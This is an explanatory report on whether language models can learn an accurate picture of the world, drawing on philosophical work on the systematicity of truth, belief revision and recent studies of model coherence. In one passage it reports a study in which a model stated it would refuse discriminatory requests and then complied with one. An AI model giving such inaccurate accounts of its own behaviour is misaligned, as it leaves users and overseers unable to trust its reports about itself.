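# Whether large language models can learn an accurate model of the world, and the assumption that truth is systematic

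## The claim and the background needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers train to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. They usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most of what such a model can represent about the world comes from human writing, which is incomplete and in places false. Whether a model can still arrive at an accurate picture of the world is partly a technical question about training and partly a philosophical question about how truths relate to one another.

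Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an optimistic answer in the April 2024 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* He said that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", that true things are all connected, and that lies "don't fit into the web of everything else that's true".

The remark came out of a conversation about bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech with no regard for truth. Klein, a journalist, thought language models were a perfect example. He had once asked an early GPT model for a college application essay about a childhood car accident that never happened, and it wrote a very good one. He contrasted this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which works on a single problem and gives a confidence score for each prediction.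 He asked whether a system much better at sorting truth from fiction would be a larger version of current models or would need a different design, as AlphaFold did.

Amodei doubted that it needed anything totally different. He himself raised the common worry that a model cannot be better than the text it learns from, and he offered arithmetic as a counterexample. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, could add 20-digit numbers with about 99.9% accuracy, although the internet is full of wrong sums. A single procedure produces all the right answers, and Amodei thought it simpler for a model to find that procedure than to reproduce a mixture of right and wrong answers. He then discussed Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and the web of truth.

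That last step is a large one, because many truths are unlike sums. A single rule determines every sum, and a wrong sum breaks that rule, but no comparable rule determines who won a local election in 1911 or what a person owes an old friend. Addition is a good example of a model doing better than its data when the truths share a compact source, such as a rule, but it is little evidence of how much of the world is like that.

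In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, Queloz (2025) argues that Amodei's optimism presupposes that truth is systematic. This means, roughly, that truths are consistent and support one another, so a reasoner can infer some from others. Where this holds, a model could in principle fill the gaps in its training text and correct the errors. Truths about values probably do not form such a system, so it will be harder for models to get beyond their data there, and people can rely less on models when deciding what to do.

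This claim is only about what is possible in principle. Queloz thinks that present models exploit the systematicity of truth only to a limited extent, and only as a by-product of training for something else.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Queloz gives figures from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After the words "the best type of pet is a", the model assigns 59.49% to "dog", 18.74% to "cat", 0.72% to "horse" and the remaining 21% to all other continuations.

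The network's adjustable values, called parameters, start out random, so its first predictions are useless. The training program shows the model a piece of text and computes a penalty for its prediction. The standard penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the penalty would be 0.52 if the next word were "dog" and 4.93 if it were "horse". Backpropagation then works out how each parameter contributed to the penalty, and the program adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model.

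The penalty depends only on what the text contains. Suppose a question recurs in the training text, always in the same context, and is followed by the right answer nine times out of ten and by a particular wrong answer one time out of ten. A model that gives 90% to the right answer and 10% to the wrong one has an average penalty of 0.33. A model that gives 99% to the right answer and 1% to the wrong one has a higher penalty, 0.47, even though it puts more weight on the truth. *Truthful AI* (2021) described language modelling as training in imitation of what humans would write, and argued, speculatively, that without modification it was unlikely to produce truthful systems. If something in pre-training does favour truth, it must be something other than the penalty itself, such as the simplicity that Amodei had in mind.

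A base model continues text, which is not yet the same as answering a question well. Post-training turns it into something people can use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. The objective is usually still to predict the next token.
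- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Developers commonly train a separate "reward model" to predict the ratings, so that they can score far more answers than people could read.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on a check that a computer can carry out, for instance whether a solution to a mathematical problem is correct or whether a piece of code runs as it should.

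Pre-training uses far more text than post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, lists pre-training, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts, followed by post-training, which consists of fine-tuning on examples, tuning on preferences and reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts pre-training at 5.93 trillion tokens, the two middle stages together at 150 billion and post-training at 45 billion, which is less than 1% of the total.

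None of these objectives is defined in terms of truth. Verifiable rewards come closest, since a wrong answer to a sum fails the check, but they only cover questions for which somebody has a check, mostly in mathematics and programming. For other questions, curators pick example answers they believe to be true, and raters mark down answers they believe to be false, so the model learns from their beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

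Some philosophers think post-training still changes what one can reasonably demand of a model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that requiring logical coherence of a base model makes no sense, because its job is to model its data and the data are not coherent. But a model fine-tuned for truthfulness can acquire the function of producing true text, and inconsistency among its internal states then counts as a fault. This argument assumes that the model has internal states resembling beliefs and that those states cause its answers in the right way. Both assumptions are open to dispute.

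### Gaps and errors in the training text

Training text omits some facts and gets others wrong. A person's birthday is one fact it may omit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that had learned everything else in print about Kalai would still have no reason to prefer one date to another.

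Many other gaps can be filled from what the text does say. If a text gives the dates of a person's birth and death but not their age at death, the age can be calculated. Amodei's optimism depends on a large share of the missing information being recoverable in this way. It also depends on models actually making these inferences, which is a separate question.

Gaps can be much larger than a single fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models tend to perform worse in languages with less text in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also show mathematically that a model fitted to the distribution of a text can be expected to produce some false statements even if every statement in the text is true. They add that real training text contains "errors and half-truths", so real error rates may well be higher.

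Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) partly measured how common these errors are in Wikipedia, which developers use widely in training. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, they drew 700 single statements at random from the English edition and had a language-model tool search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The tool flagged 44 statements, and human checkers confirmed 23, or about 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). This is a lower bound, since the tool can miss contradictions. In one example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the title 23 years too early, which would be the year of his birth.

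The figure measures contradictions, not the share of Wikipedia that is false. When two statements contradict each other, one of them may be correct, and a false statement is not counted if nothing else in the encyclopedia contradicts it. Amodei's picture works well for errors like the duke's title, where the wrong date contradicts other dates, but an invented birthday for an obscure person contradicts nothing else.

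Developers now often let a model search the web or consult a database of recent facts, which helps fill gaps in its knowledge but does less to correct its errors. Klein complained in the interview that he could tell a bad answer was coming when GPT-4 began to search, because it could not distinguish good sources from bad ones. Search tools have improved since 2024, but a system that looks things up still has to determine which of two conflicting pages is right.

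### What a model represents and what it outputs

When a model answers a question, its network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another, and converts them into probabilities for the next token only at the end. The activations can carry information that never reaches the answer. On The Ezra Klein Show, Amodei granted that nothing in a model's inputs and outputs marks a statement as true or false, but said that researchers sometimes find indicators inside the model that do. He reasoned that a model in training has to predict both true and false text, and that keeping track of which is which helps it do so.

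There is some evidence that a language model can hold information that its answers don't show. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared rankings of candidate answers to factual questions, using either a score computed from a model's internal states or scores based on its observable outputs. In all three models tested, the internal score ranked the answers more accurately, with an average relative gap of 40%. So a false answer does not prove that the model lacks the relevant information. A true answer is also limited evidence of what the model knows, since it may be a lucky guess or a sentence copied from the training text.

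Researchers often use the term "world model" when discussing a system's internal representations. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Researchers today don't agree on a definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reserves the term for compressed models of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, the kind a robot needs. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

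Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that researchers can test. Let *w* be a state of the world, and let α(*w*) be the data it gives rise to. The network turns the data into activations, *f*(α(*w*)). It contains a world model if some simple function *g* can read off from those activations a simplified description of the world, φ(*w*):

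φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*(α(*w*)))

Their example is a network from 2017 trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The world here includes the reviewers and their feelings, and the data are the texts of the reviews. The activity of a single neuron indicated whether the writer was pleased or displeased, so *g* reads that neuron, and φ is the judgement a human reader would make. In practice the two sides need only match approximately. Li and colleagues also require *g* to be simple, since a complicated enough function could produce the description by itself. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can extract the same description directly from the data.

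On this definition, good performance does not prove that a system has a world model. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition is still minimal, since a single neuron that represents sentiment can meet it. Amodei's idea of a web is much stricter, because one fact in a web has to bear on another. This report therefore uses "world model" to mean an internal representation of how things are and how they depend on one another, which a system uses for its predictions or answers. A world model in this sense can be wrong even if it is detailed.

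Whether Amodei's optimism is justified depends on several questions. What does it mean for truth to be systematic, and how is that supposed to lead to accurate models? Does learning to predict text favour truth, and do models infer facts that are missing from their data? Is coherence a guide to truth, and can it be used to correct a model? Is a model's own picture of the world coherent? Which factual truths are hard to fit into one system, and do truths about values form a system at all? If they don't, what can models learn about values, and who should decide when values conflict?

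## What it means for truth to be systematic

The claim that truth is systematic combines two properties, consistency and coherence. A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together, and coherent if they also support one another. A third property, comprehensiveness, is how much of the truth in a domain the set covers. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher lists the same three properties in *The Systemic Harmony of Fact* (2005), but calls coherence "cohesiveness".

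The claim that truth is systematic can be about all truths or only those of one domain. The truths of chemistry include everything that is true about chemistry, so comprehensiveness is only an issue for representations of them, such as textbooks and language models, which all leave some out.

Consistency is easy to get. "Bach had twenty children" and "Copper conducts electricity" are consistent because they have nothing to do with each other. A false theory can also be consistent if its defenders patch it often enough. Queloz mentions Ptolemaic astronomy, which placed the earth at the centre of the universe and explained the paths of the planets by epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones. When observations contradicted the model, astronomers could add another epicycle, which removed the contradiction but gave no new reason to believe the theory.

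Coherence is more demanding. In Queloz's example, the fact that New York is east of San Francisco implies that San Francisco is west of New York, and rules out New York being west of San Francisco. One truth can also support another without proving it. Rescher describes a tree that casts a ten-foot shadow when a ten-foot pole casts a one-foot shadow, which is good evidence that the tree is about a hundred feet tall. The tree's species and soil may explain its height. These facts make one another more credible, although the species and soil do not guarantee the height.

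### Recovering a lost truth

Rescher illustrates coherence with a noughts-and-crosses grid that holds a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Seven things are true of it:

1. The grid contains exactly one x.
2. The x is not in the first row.
3. The x is not in the third row.
4. The x is not in the second column.
5. The x is not in the third column.
6. The x is not on a diagonal.
7. The x is not in the square where the third column meets the second row.

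If we remove (5), we can still deduce it from the other truths. By (1), (2) and (3), there is one x and it is in the middle row. That leaves three squares, and (7) excludes the right-hand one, so the x is not in the third column.

Most of the others can also be restored if deleted. (7) follows from (5). (2) and (3) each follow from (1), (4), (5) and (6), because an x in the first column that avoids both diagonals has to be in the middle row. (4) follows from (2), (3) and (6), which place the x in the middle row but not in the centre. (6) follows from (2), (3) and (4). But (1) can't be restored, because the other six truths describe where one x is and would still hold of that x if there were a second one in a corner. (1) is therefore a counterexample to Rescher's claim that a reasoner can always restore a deleted fact from what remains.

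How much a reasoner can restore also depends on how much they already know. Someone who knows only (1), (4), (5) and (6) can work out the whole square, but not if they lose any one of the four. Without (5), for example, the x could be at either end of the middle row.

The entries in a list of strangers' birthdays, by contrast, do not constrain one another. Suppose the list gives 9 May for Okafor, 30 November for Lind and 2 February for Sato. These dates are consistent, but any others would be too. If someone deletes Lind's date, the other two do not rule out any day of the year for it, and neither would the birthdays of ten thousand other strangers.

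Rescher has a general argument that would cover even this list. It starts with any *n* truths that have no connection with one another, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and adds their conjunction, "*p*₁ and *p*₂ and … and *p*ₙ". Each member of the enlarged set then follows from the others, because the conjunction implies each of the single truths, and the single truths together imply the conjunction.

The argument is valid, but it makes recoverability too easy. In the birthday example, the extra truth is a long sentence that repeats the whole list, so it restores Lind's birthday only because it contains a copy of it. Nobody could have written that sentence without already knowing the date. Coherence can help fill gaps in what people or models have learned only if the missing truth follows from others they could have learned without it. The tree's height meets this condition, since anyone can measure the tree's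 shadow without knowing how tall it is.

### Burley's principle

If truths connect, errors may travel along the connections. Rescher presents an extreme version of this worry under the name "Burley's principle", after the medieval logician Walter Burley. According to the principle, anyone who assumes a falsehood that might have been true can go on to prove any other falsehood compatible with it. The proof is short:

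1. Start from two unrelated truths. P is "you are not in Rome" and Q is "you are not a bishop".
2. P implies "P or not-Q", that is, "you are not in Rome or you are a bishop". An "or" statement is true as soon as one of its halves is.
3. Now suppose not-P, that you are in Rome, and keep "P or not-Q".
4. One half of "P or not-Q" has to be true, and the supposition excludes P. So not-Q is true, and you are a bishop.

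Nothing in the proof depends on bishops, and Q could have been almost any truth, so a single false assumption seems to put every other belief at risk. Rescher concludes that changing one fact endangers all the others. Queloz takes this as a warning that language models might extrapolate a web of falsehoods from a single one.

Around 1302, Burley wrote about a kind of disputation game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes. An opponent puts forward a false statement, and the respondent has to grant it for the rest of the game. The respondent must also grant whatever follows from it together with earlier answers, deny whatever conflicts with them, and answer everything else truthfully. For example, the opponent might start with "You are in Rome" and then put forward "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop". The second statement neither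 follows from the first nor conflicts with it, and it is true because the respondent is not in Rome, so the respondent grants it. The respondent must then grant "You are a bishop", because it follows from the two statements already granted.

The outcome depends on the order of the questions. If the opponent had first put forward "You are a bishop", the respondent would truthfully have denied it, and would then have had to deny the "or" statement too. Burley knew this and advised players to watch the order, but it did not trouble him because the game was about logical relations between sentences rather than what would be true in Rome.

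Some of his successors were more troubled by the proof. Richard Kilvington thought the respondent should answer as if he were really in Rome, and being in Rome would not make him a bishop. Roger Swyneshed had the respondent disregard earlier answers. That blocks the proof, but a respondent who follows Swyneshed's rules may have to grant an "or" statement and deny both of its halves.

Outside the game, the mistake is in step 3. You accepted "P or not-Q" only because you accepted P, so when you drop P you have no reason left to believe it. The same trick can also prove the opposite, Q, that you are not a bishop, because P implies "P or Q" and you could keep that statement after dropping P. The two "or" statements together imply P, so if you drop P, you have to drop at least one of them. It makes more sense to keep "P or Q", because Q supports it too.

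### Deciding which beliefs to give up

Burley's puzzle is a special case of a problem that logicians and computer scientists study under the name of belief revision. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, developed what became its standard framework, AGM, named after their initials. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows from it. To accept a new sentence A that contradicts K, the believer first removes not-A and then adds A with all its consequences:

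K \* A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

Here \* stands for revising, ÷ for removing and + for adding. Adding a sentence is mechanical, but removing one is harder because other sentences in K may imply it, and then some of those must be removed too.

Gärdenfors (1992) gives a simple example in *Belief Revision*. A database contains four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one statement has to be dropped, but "logical considerations alone do not tell you which beliefs to give up". Someone who drops the statement that all European swans are white then has to choose a replacement. One candidate, "All European swans except the one in the trap are white", is as much of a patch as an extra epicycle.

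The same thing happens on Rescher's grid if someone learns that the x is in the third column after all. They can give up (7) and place the x at the right-hand end of the middle row, or keep (7) and move the x to the top or bottom corner, which means giving up (6) together with (2) or (3). Rescher writes that one would have to deny either (4) or (7), but this looks like a slip, since an x in the third column is not in the second. All three positions are logically possible, and logic gives no reason to prefer any of them.

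A natural policy is to keep as many old beliefs as possible. Gärdenfors reports a theorem that, under this policy, a single correction leaves the believer with an opinion on every question that the language can express. The reason is a general form of Burley's trick. Anyone who believes P is committed, for any sentence R, to both "P or R" and "P or not-R". If the believer gives up P and keeps as much as possible, exactly one of the two remains. Together with the new belief not-P, "P or R" implies R, and "P or not-R" implies not-R. A person who found out that they were in Rome would therefore acquire a view on whether the number of stars is even. According to *Rationally Choosing Beliefs* (Arló-Costa, 2006), the three founders considered this result unacceptable.

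The most cautious policy also fails. There are usually several largest sets of old beliefs that don't imply P, and the believer could keep only the beliefs that all of these sets share. But another theorem shows that only the new sentence and its consequences would then remain after the correction, so learning of one black swan would remove everything else from the database.

AGM takes a middle course, in which the believer keeps the beliefs that the best of these sets share. One way to pick out the best sets is to rank beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how useful a belief is for inquiry and decisions, and so how reluctant the believer should be to give it up. When the believer gives up P, they keep another belief X if and only if "P or X" is more entrenched than P.

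In Burley's example, Q stays if "P or Q" is more entrenched than P, and "P or not-Q" stays if it is more entrenched than P. They cannot both be more entrenched than P, because together they amount to P, and on Gärdenfors's rules a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker half. Someone who knows from their own career that they are not a bishop will rank "P or Q" higher than "P or not-Q". They can then learn that they are in Rome without concluding that they are a bishop.

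Gärdenfors thinks it would be a mistake to expect logic to supply the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) suggests that beliefs in laws of nature should generally outrank beliefs in single facts, because they explain more. This is a rough guide at best, since most people faced with the black bird would give up the generalisation about swans before the belief that Sweden is in Europe.

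Another approach keeps a record of which beliefs are basic and which follow from them, and discards the derived ones when they lose their support. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

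Bob reasons much as Burley's respondent does. His "if and only if" implies "the party will support the subsidy or Smith will not vote for it", which has the form "P or not-Q". But his reason for believing this is that Smith follows her party, and the news doesn't undermine that, so he is right to change his mind about her vote.

Errors therefore spread along connections that a believer has independent grounds to accept. If Bob's news about the party had been false, it would also have misled him about Smith, whereas a wrong birthday on a list of strangers would not mislead anyone about anything else. In a more coherent domain, a reasoner can infer more from partial knowledge, but accepting a single falsehood can also lead to more false beliefs.

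### Three similar ideas

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines the coherence theory as the view that what makes a proposition true is its coherence with some specified set of propositions. Its main rival, the correspondence theory, holds that a proposition is true because it fits the facts. The thesis that truth is systematic is compatible with either theory. On Rescher's grid, "the x is not in the third column" is true because of where the x is, but a reasoner can still infer it from other truths.

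The choice between the two theories affects how much the thesis claims. If truth is coherence with the right set, some systematicity follows from the definition. If truth is correspondence, the facts of a domain still have to be shown to be systematically related, and they may not be. Many philosophers also treat coherence as a reason to believe something, but not as the nature of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes this as the usual position among modern coherentists. Whether coherence is a good reason for belief is a separate dispute.

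AI researchers know the phrase "systematicity of thought" from a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and argued that neural networks were poorly suited to explain this. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, reports that recent networks have met much of this challenge.

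Their point concerned which thoughts a mind can form, whether or not those thoughts are true. "John loves Mary" can be true while "Mary loves John" is false. A network could therefore recombine concepts perfectly and still have an incoherent picture of the world. Queloz calls the ability to recombine concepts "microsystematicity". He uses "macrosystematicity" for the much older ideal of a body of thought that is consistent, coherent and comprehensive and rests on few principles. Even macrosystematicity is an ideal for thinkers, and it remains an open question whether the truths they are trying to capture have the same structure.

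A domain can be systematic without being simple, though Amodei's phrase "relatively simple web of truth" conflates the two. In a village's family tree, for example, the fact that two villagers are cousins can be deduced from the facts about parents and children, but no short rule generates who married whom.

Coherence and compression are somewhat linked, because a truth that follows from others does not have to be listed separately. Four of the seven truths about the grid, for example, were enough to determine the rest. But the list that remains can still be enormous. Conversely, a short computer program can produce a long sequence of numbers that look random. The sequence is highly compressible, but someone who sees all but one of the numbers, and does not have the program, usually has no practical way to work out the missing one. Rescher treats simplicity as one of several features of a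 good system, and warns that a system may have to give up some simplicity to be complete.

### From one system to many domains

The idea of truth as a system is much older than this debate. Queloz traces it from the Stoics, who spoke of a "system of the world", through Leibniz, Christian Wolff and Kant to Hegel and Whitehead. In the eighteenth century, Wolff defined a system as a collection of truths arranged according to the principles that connect them. Kant treated systematic unity as a regulative ideal, a goal that guides inquiry but that inquiry may never reach. Later idealists went further. According to the encyclopedia article *Coherence Theory of Truth*, F. H. Bradley held that single statements are only partly true and that only the whole system is wholly true.

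Like Kant, Rescher is cautious about human knowledge and sees no reason to assume in advance that we will succeed in systematising it. But he thinks truth itself must form a system. Part of his case is logical and rests on the conjunction argument and Burley's principle. Both rely on compound sentences that anyone can build from unrelated facts, so neither distinguishes the grid from the list of birthdays.

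Rescher also has a physical argument, which is better. Suppose there were one more pebble on a river bank. It would have to come from somewhere, and it would displace air or water, which would have to go somewhere too. If a little boy threw it, he must have been standing nearby, and something must have brought him there. Rescher is right that the change would not stop at the pebble. But we can't answer his question "which little boy?" from the pebble. Facts can depend on one another even when a reasoner can't infer one from the other, and a model would need to make such inferences to fill a gap.

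Systematicity is best understood here as a matter of degree. It depends on how large a share of the truths in a domain a reasoner could infer from the rest, how many other truths each inference would require, and how certain the result would be. Every entry in a multiplication table follows from the others with the help of a few rules. Facts about a historical figure's life vary more in how well they can be inferred. A reasoner could estimate her year of birth from the year she left school, but probably could not work out the day she was born from anything else that anyone wrote down.

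A domain can fail to be systematic in more than one way. Facts about strangers' birthdays are consistent with one another, and they are asystematic only because none of them supports any other. Queloz raises the more serious possibility that truths about values can conflict, in which case they would not even be consistent.

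## The argument from systematic truth to accurate models

Systematic truth is not enough to make a language model more accurate than its training text. The model also needs enough truths to start from, the ability to reason from them, and training or prompting that gets it to do so. Queloz does not set out the argument behind Amodei's optimism in numbered steps, but for any one domain it comes to roughly this:

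1. The truths of the domain are consistent and coherent.
2. The training data contain enough of these truths to imply many of the missing ones and to conflict with many of the errors.
3. A model can detect how statements bear on one another and draw inferences from them.
4. Training, or the way people use the model, leads it to do this.
5. So the model can fill many of the gaps in its data and reject many of the errors.

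Premise 1 is false of strangers' birthdays, and also of values if, as pluralists hold, truths about values conflict.

Premise 2 can fail even in a perfectly systematic domain. For example, a lost language had a systematic grammar, but ten surviving inscriptions may be too few to reconstruct it. The premise also fails if the errors in the data outnumber the truths or support one another.

Computational complexity limits premise 3. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, points out that checking a whole set of probabilities for coherence is NP-complete, so all known exact methods can become impossibly slow as the set grows. People face the same limit, but checking statements two or three at a time remains feasible and still allows much useful inference. For example, comparing statements about three cities is enough to catch many mistakes in geography.

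Premise 4 fails if a model could make an inference but doesn't. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that cannot say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but answers correctly when the prompt includes the years of his birth and death, 1889 and 1977. This model can do the subtraction. If it has also stored the two dates, it fails only because nothing makes it combine them.

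### Self-completion and self-correction

Queloz calls the two halves of the conclusion self-completion and self-correction. Self-completion means using the truths in the training data to infer ones that are missing, as with the deleted truth on Rescher's grid. Self-correction means rejecting falsehoods in the data because they do not fit with the rest. Self-correction is harder because, as in the black swan example, one cannot tell from a conflict which statement is false.

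Falsehoods can also fit together. Queloz imagines a detective whose witnesses have colluded on a story. For example, three of them might claim to have dined with the suspect, and agree about the menu, the waiter and the bill. The detective would believe them until she found out that the restaurant was closed that night. She would then have reason to doubt whatever else the three had told her and to reconsider a fourth witness whom she had dismissed.

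The detective's conclusion depends heavily on the fact that the restaurant was closed. Without it, she has two consistent stories, and the liars' version may well be the more coherent one, since they rehearsed it. She didn't learn that the restaurant was closed by checking for coherence, but doing so let her use that fact against many other statements, including some that had nothing to do with restaurants.

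Queloz suggests that when two webs of statements are equally coherent, developers could treat certain authoritative sources as settled and use them to break the tie. But someone would have to choose those sources, and a mistake in one of them would spread through the same connections. Calling this process "self-correction" slightly overstates how much the model can do without outside help.

Training for coherence alone can also produce a model whose answers are coherent but uninformative. When Dragonevskiy penalised models for giving incoherent probabilities to related claims, half of the training runs ended this way. For example, a model that gives 50% to every claim and 50% to its negation satisfies the rule that the two must add up to 100%. The problem went away when he added a second penalty that tied the probabilities to how often claims were true.

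Akyürek and colleagues had already built a form of self-correction in 2024, using Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The model starts with a set of statements and writes others that follow from or contradict each one. It then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, picks the most probable consistent combination, and trains on the result. For example, if it gives a high probability to Emperor Meiji being the first emperor of modern Japan, it should reject the claim that he was the last Japanese emperor.

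The starting statements can come from a trusted source, in which case the method holds them fixed as true, or from the model itself. When they came from the model, the method raised accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency check, accuracy rose only to 77.5%.

This method of self-correction uses the model's existing knowledge in place of an independent fact. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version, without the consistency check, makes the right answer to a question more likely under two conditions. The model's answers to the related starting questions must be right with at least some probability *p*\*, and being given a right answer to one of them must multiply the model's chance of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/*p*\* on average. If 80% of the starting answers are right, a right one must raise that chance by a quarter,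 say from 40% to 50%. If only 20% are right, the chance must increase fivefold, which will rarely happen. So the guarantee mostly covers subjects on which the model is already fairly accurate.

### Why accuracy does not require systematic truth

Queloz argues that systematicity makes progress easier and that its absence makes progress "correspondingly harder". He adds that models may yet find other ways past their training data. The stronger claim, that a model can be accurate about a domain only if the domain's truths are systematic, does not follow from the premises, which describe one way to achieve accuracy. If premise 1 is false, models cannot achieve accuracy in that way, but they may be able to in others.

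The simplest way for a model to become accurate is to memorize facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that a reader could not easily guess. The models saw the text leading up to each fact, then completed the sentence or answered a question about the fact. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Memorization can make a model accurate wherever its data are good, whether or not the facts are connected, but it does not take the model beyond those data.

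A model can also get a fact from outside its training data, either from a user or by looking it up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models answered questions requiring several facts better when they could retrieve documents than when they relied on memory. A model can't work out Adam Kalai's birthday by reasoning, but one reliable document would be enough to establish it.

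Language models can also run code. A program can do a long calculation exactly. It can also count the records in a file or take a reading from an instrument, which adds information that was not in the training text. But a program that runs may still misdescribe its subject. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models wrote programs to represent games. Of 135 programs, 134 passed the checks for validity, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. Some of the others were probably reasonable alternatives, since a game can often be formalised in more than one way. The most common fault was structure that the reference did not contain.

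Finally, a model can learn by trying things out. In a 2026 interview with Amodei, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast mentioned the environments that developers build for models to practise using Excel, PowerPoint and a web browser. A model in such an environment learns from the results of its actions, so it can discover that a command does not do what the manual says. Likewise, an experiment can reveal an error that appears in every textbook.

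None of these routes requires the truths of a domain to support one another, but without that support the model has to obtain each fact separately, which is laborious. This is a good reason to accept Queloz's weaker claim when comparing domains that are otherwise alike. A model can memorise the capitals of all the world's countries more easily than it can master mathematics, although mathematics is far more systematic.

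### What training does for coherence

Queloz doubts that ordinary training does much to satisfy premise 4. Training a model to predict the next token does not seem to reward coherence as such. A model might still learn to track coherence, because text that fits what came before is often likely to come next. But he judged that pre-training alone gave models only a rudimentary sensitivity to coherence, which held within a sentence or paragraph and broke down over longer passages.

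Dragonevskiy shows with a simple case that next-token training can even reward inconsistency. Two authors write equal amounts. One always asserts a claim and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other always denies it and writes informally 80% of the time. The best possible predictor of their texts gives the claim a probability of 80% in a formal context and 20% in an informal one. In general, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two probabilities differ by ρ. They are correct as predictions about the authors, but the truth of the claim does not depend on how casually a user asks about it. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not close the gap, because the training objective rewards the inconsistent answers.

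Queloz thinks fine-tuning and human ratings help indirectly, because curators and raters tend to favour coherent answers. But they mostly judge one exchange at a time, so they don't see when the model gave someone else the opposite answer. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models' reports of their own behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, then complied with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. Standard training scores the two answers separately, so they don't have to be consistent.

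Perfectly coherent answers would not show that a model satisfies premise 4. Queloz distinguishes producing coherent output from relying on the coherence of the facts to produce it. A model can write that an invented duke was born in 1600, received his title at 20 in 1620 and died at 50 in 1650, and these dates fit together even though the duke never existed. A model would be relying on the coherence of the facts if it rejected Wikipedia's wrong date for François de Bourbon-Montpensier's title because that date did not fit the rest of his life. Queloz thought developers had left this second ability "largely untapped" as a target for training. The method of Akyürek and colleagues is an early, small-scale exception.

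### What has changed since early 2025

Queloz submitted his paper in November 2024, and the journal accepted it the following February. His distinctions do not depend on when he wrote, but his description of how models perform does, including his claim that they tend to become less coherent as conversations get longer.

That is less true of recent models. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, a fact, rule or format to respect for the rest of a conversation. On average, the models answered properly and kept to it 90.9% of the time at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much weaker than the others and lost ten points. This is only indirect evidence about Queloz's claim, because a model can follow an instruction reliably and still contradict itself about the world.

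Long conversations still cause trouble when a user reveals a problem bit by bit. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) follows up an experiment in which 15 models did much worse on mathematical word problems presented in this way, mainly because they guessed at missing details and answered too soon. Deleting the models' own earlier replies recovered part of the loss, so their early guesses seem to have misled them later. Retrieval does not remove the problem either, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*

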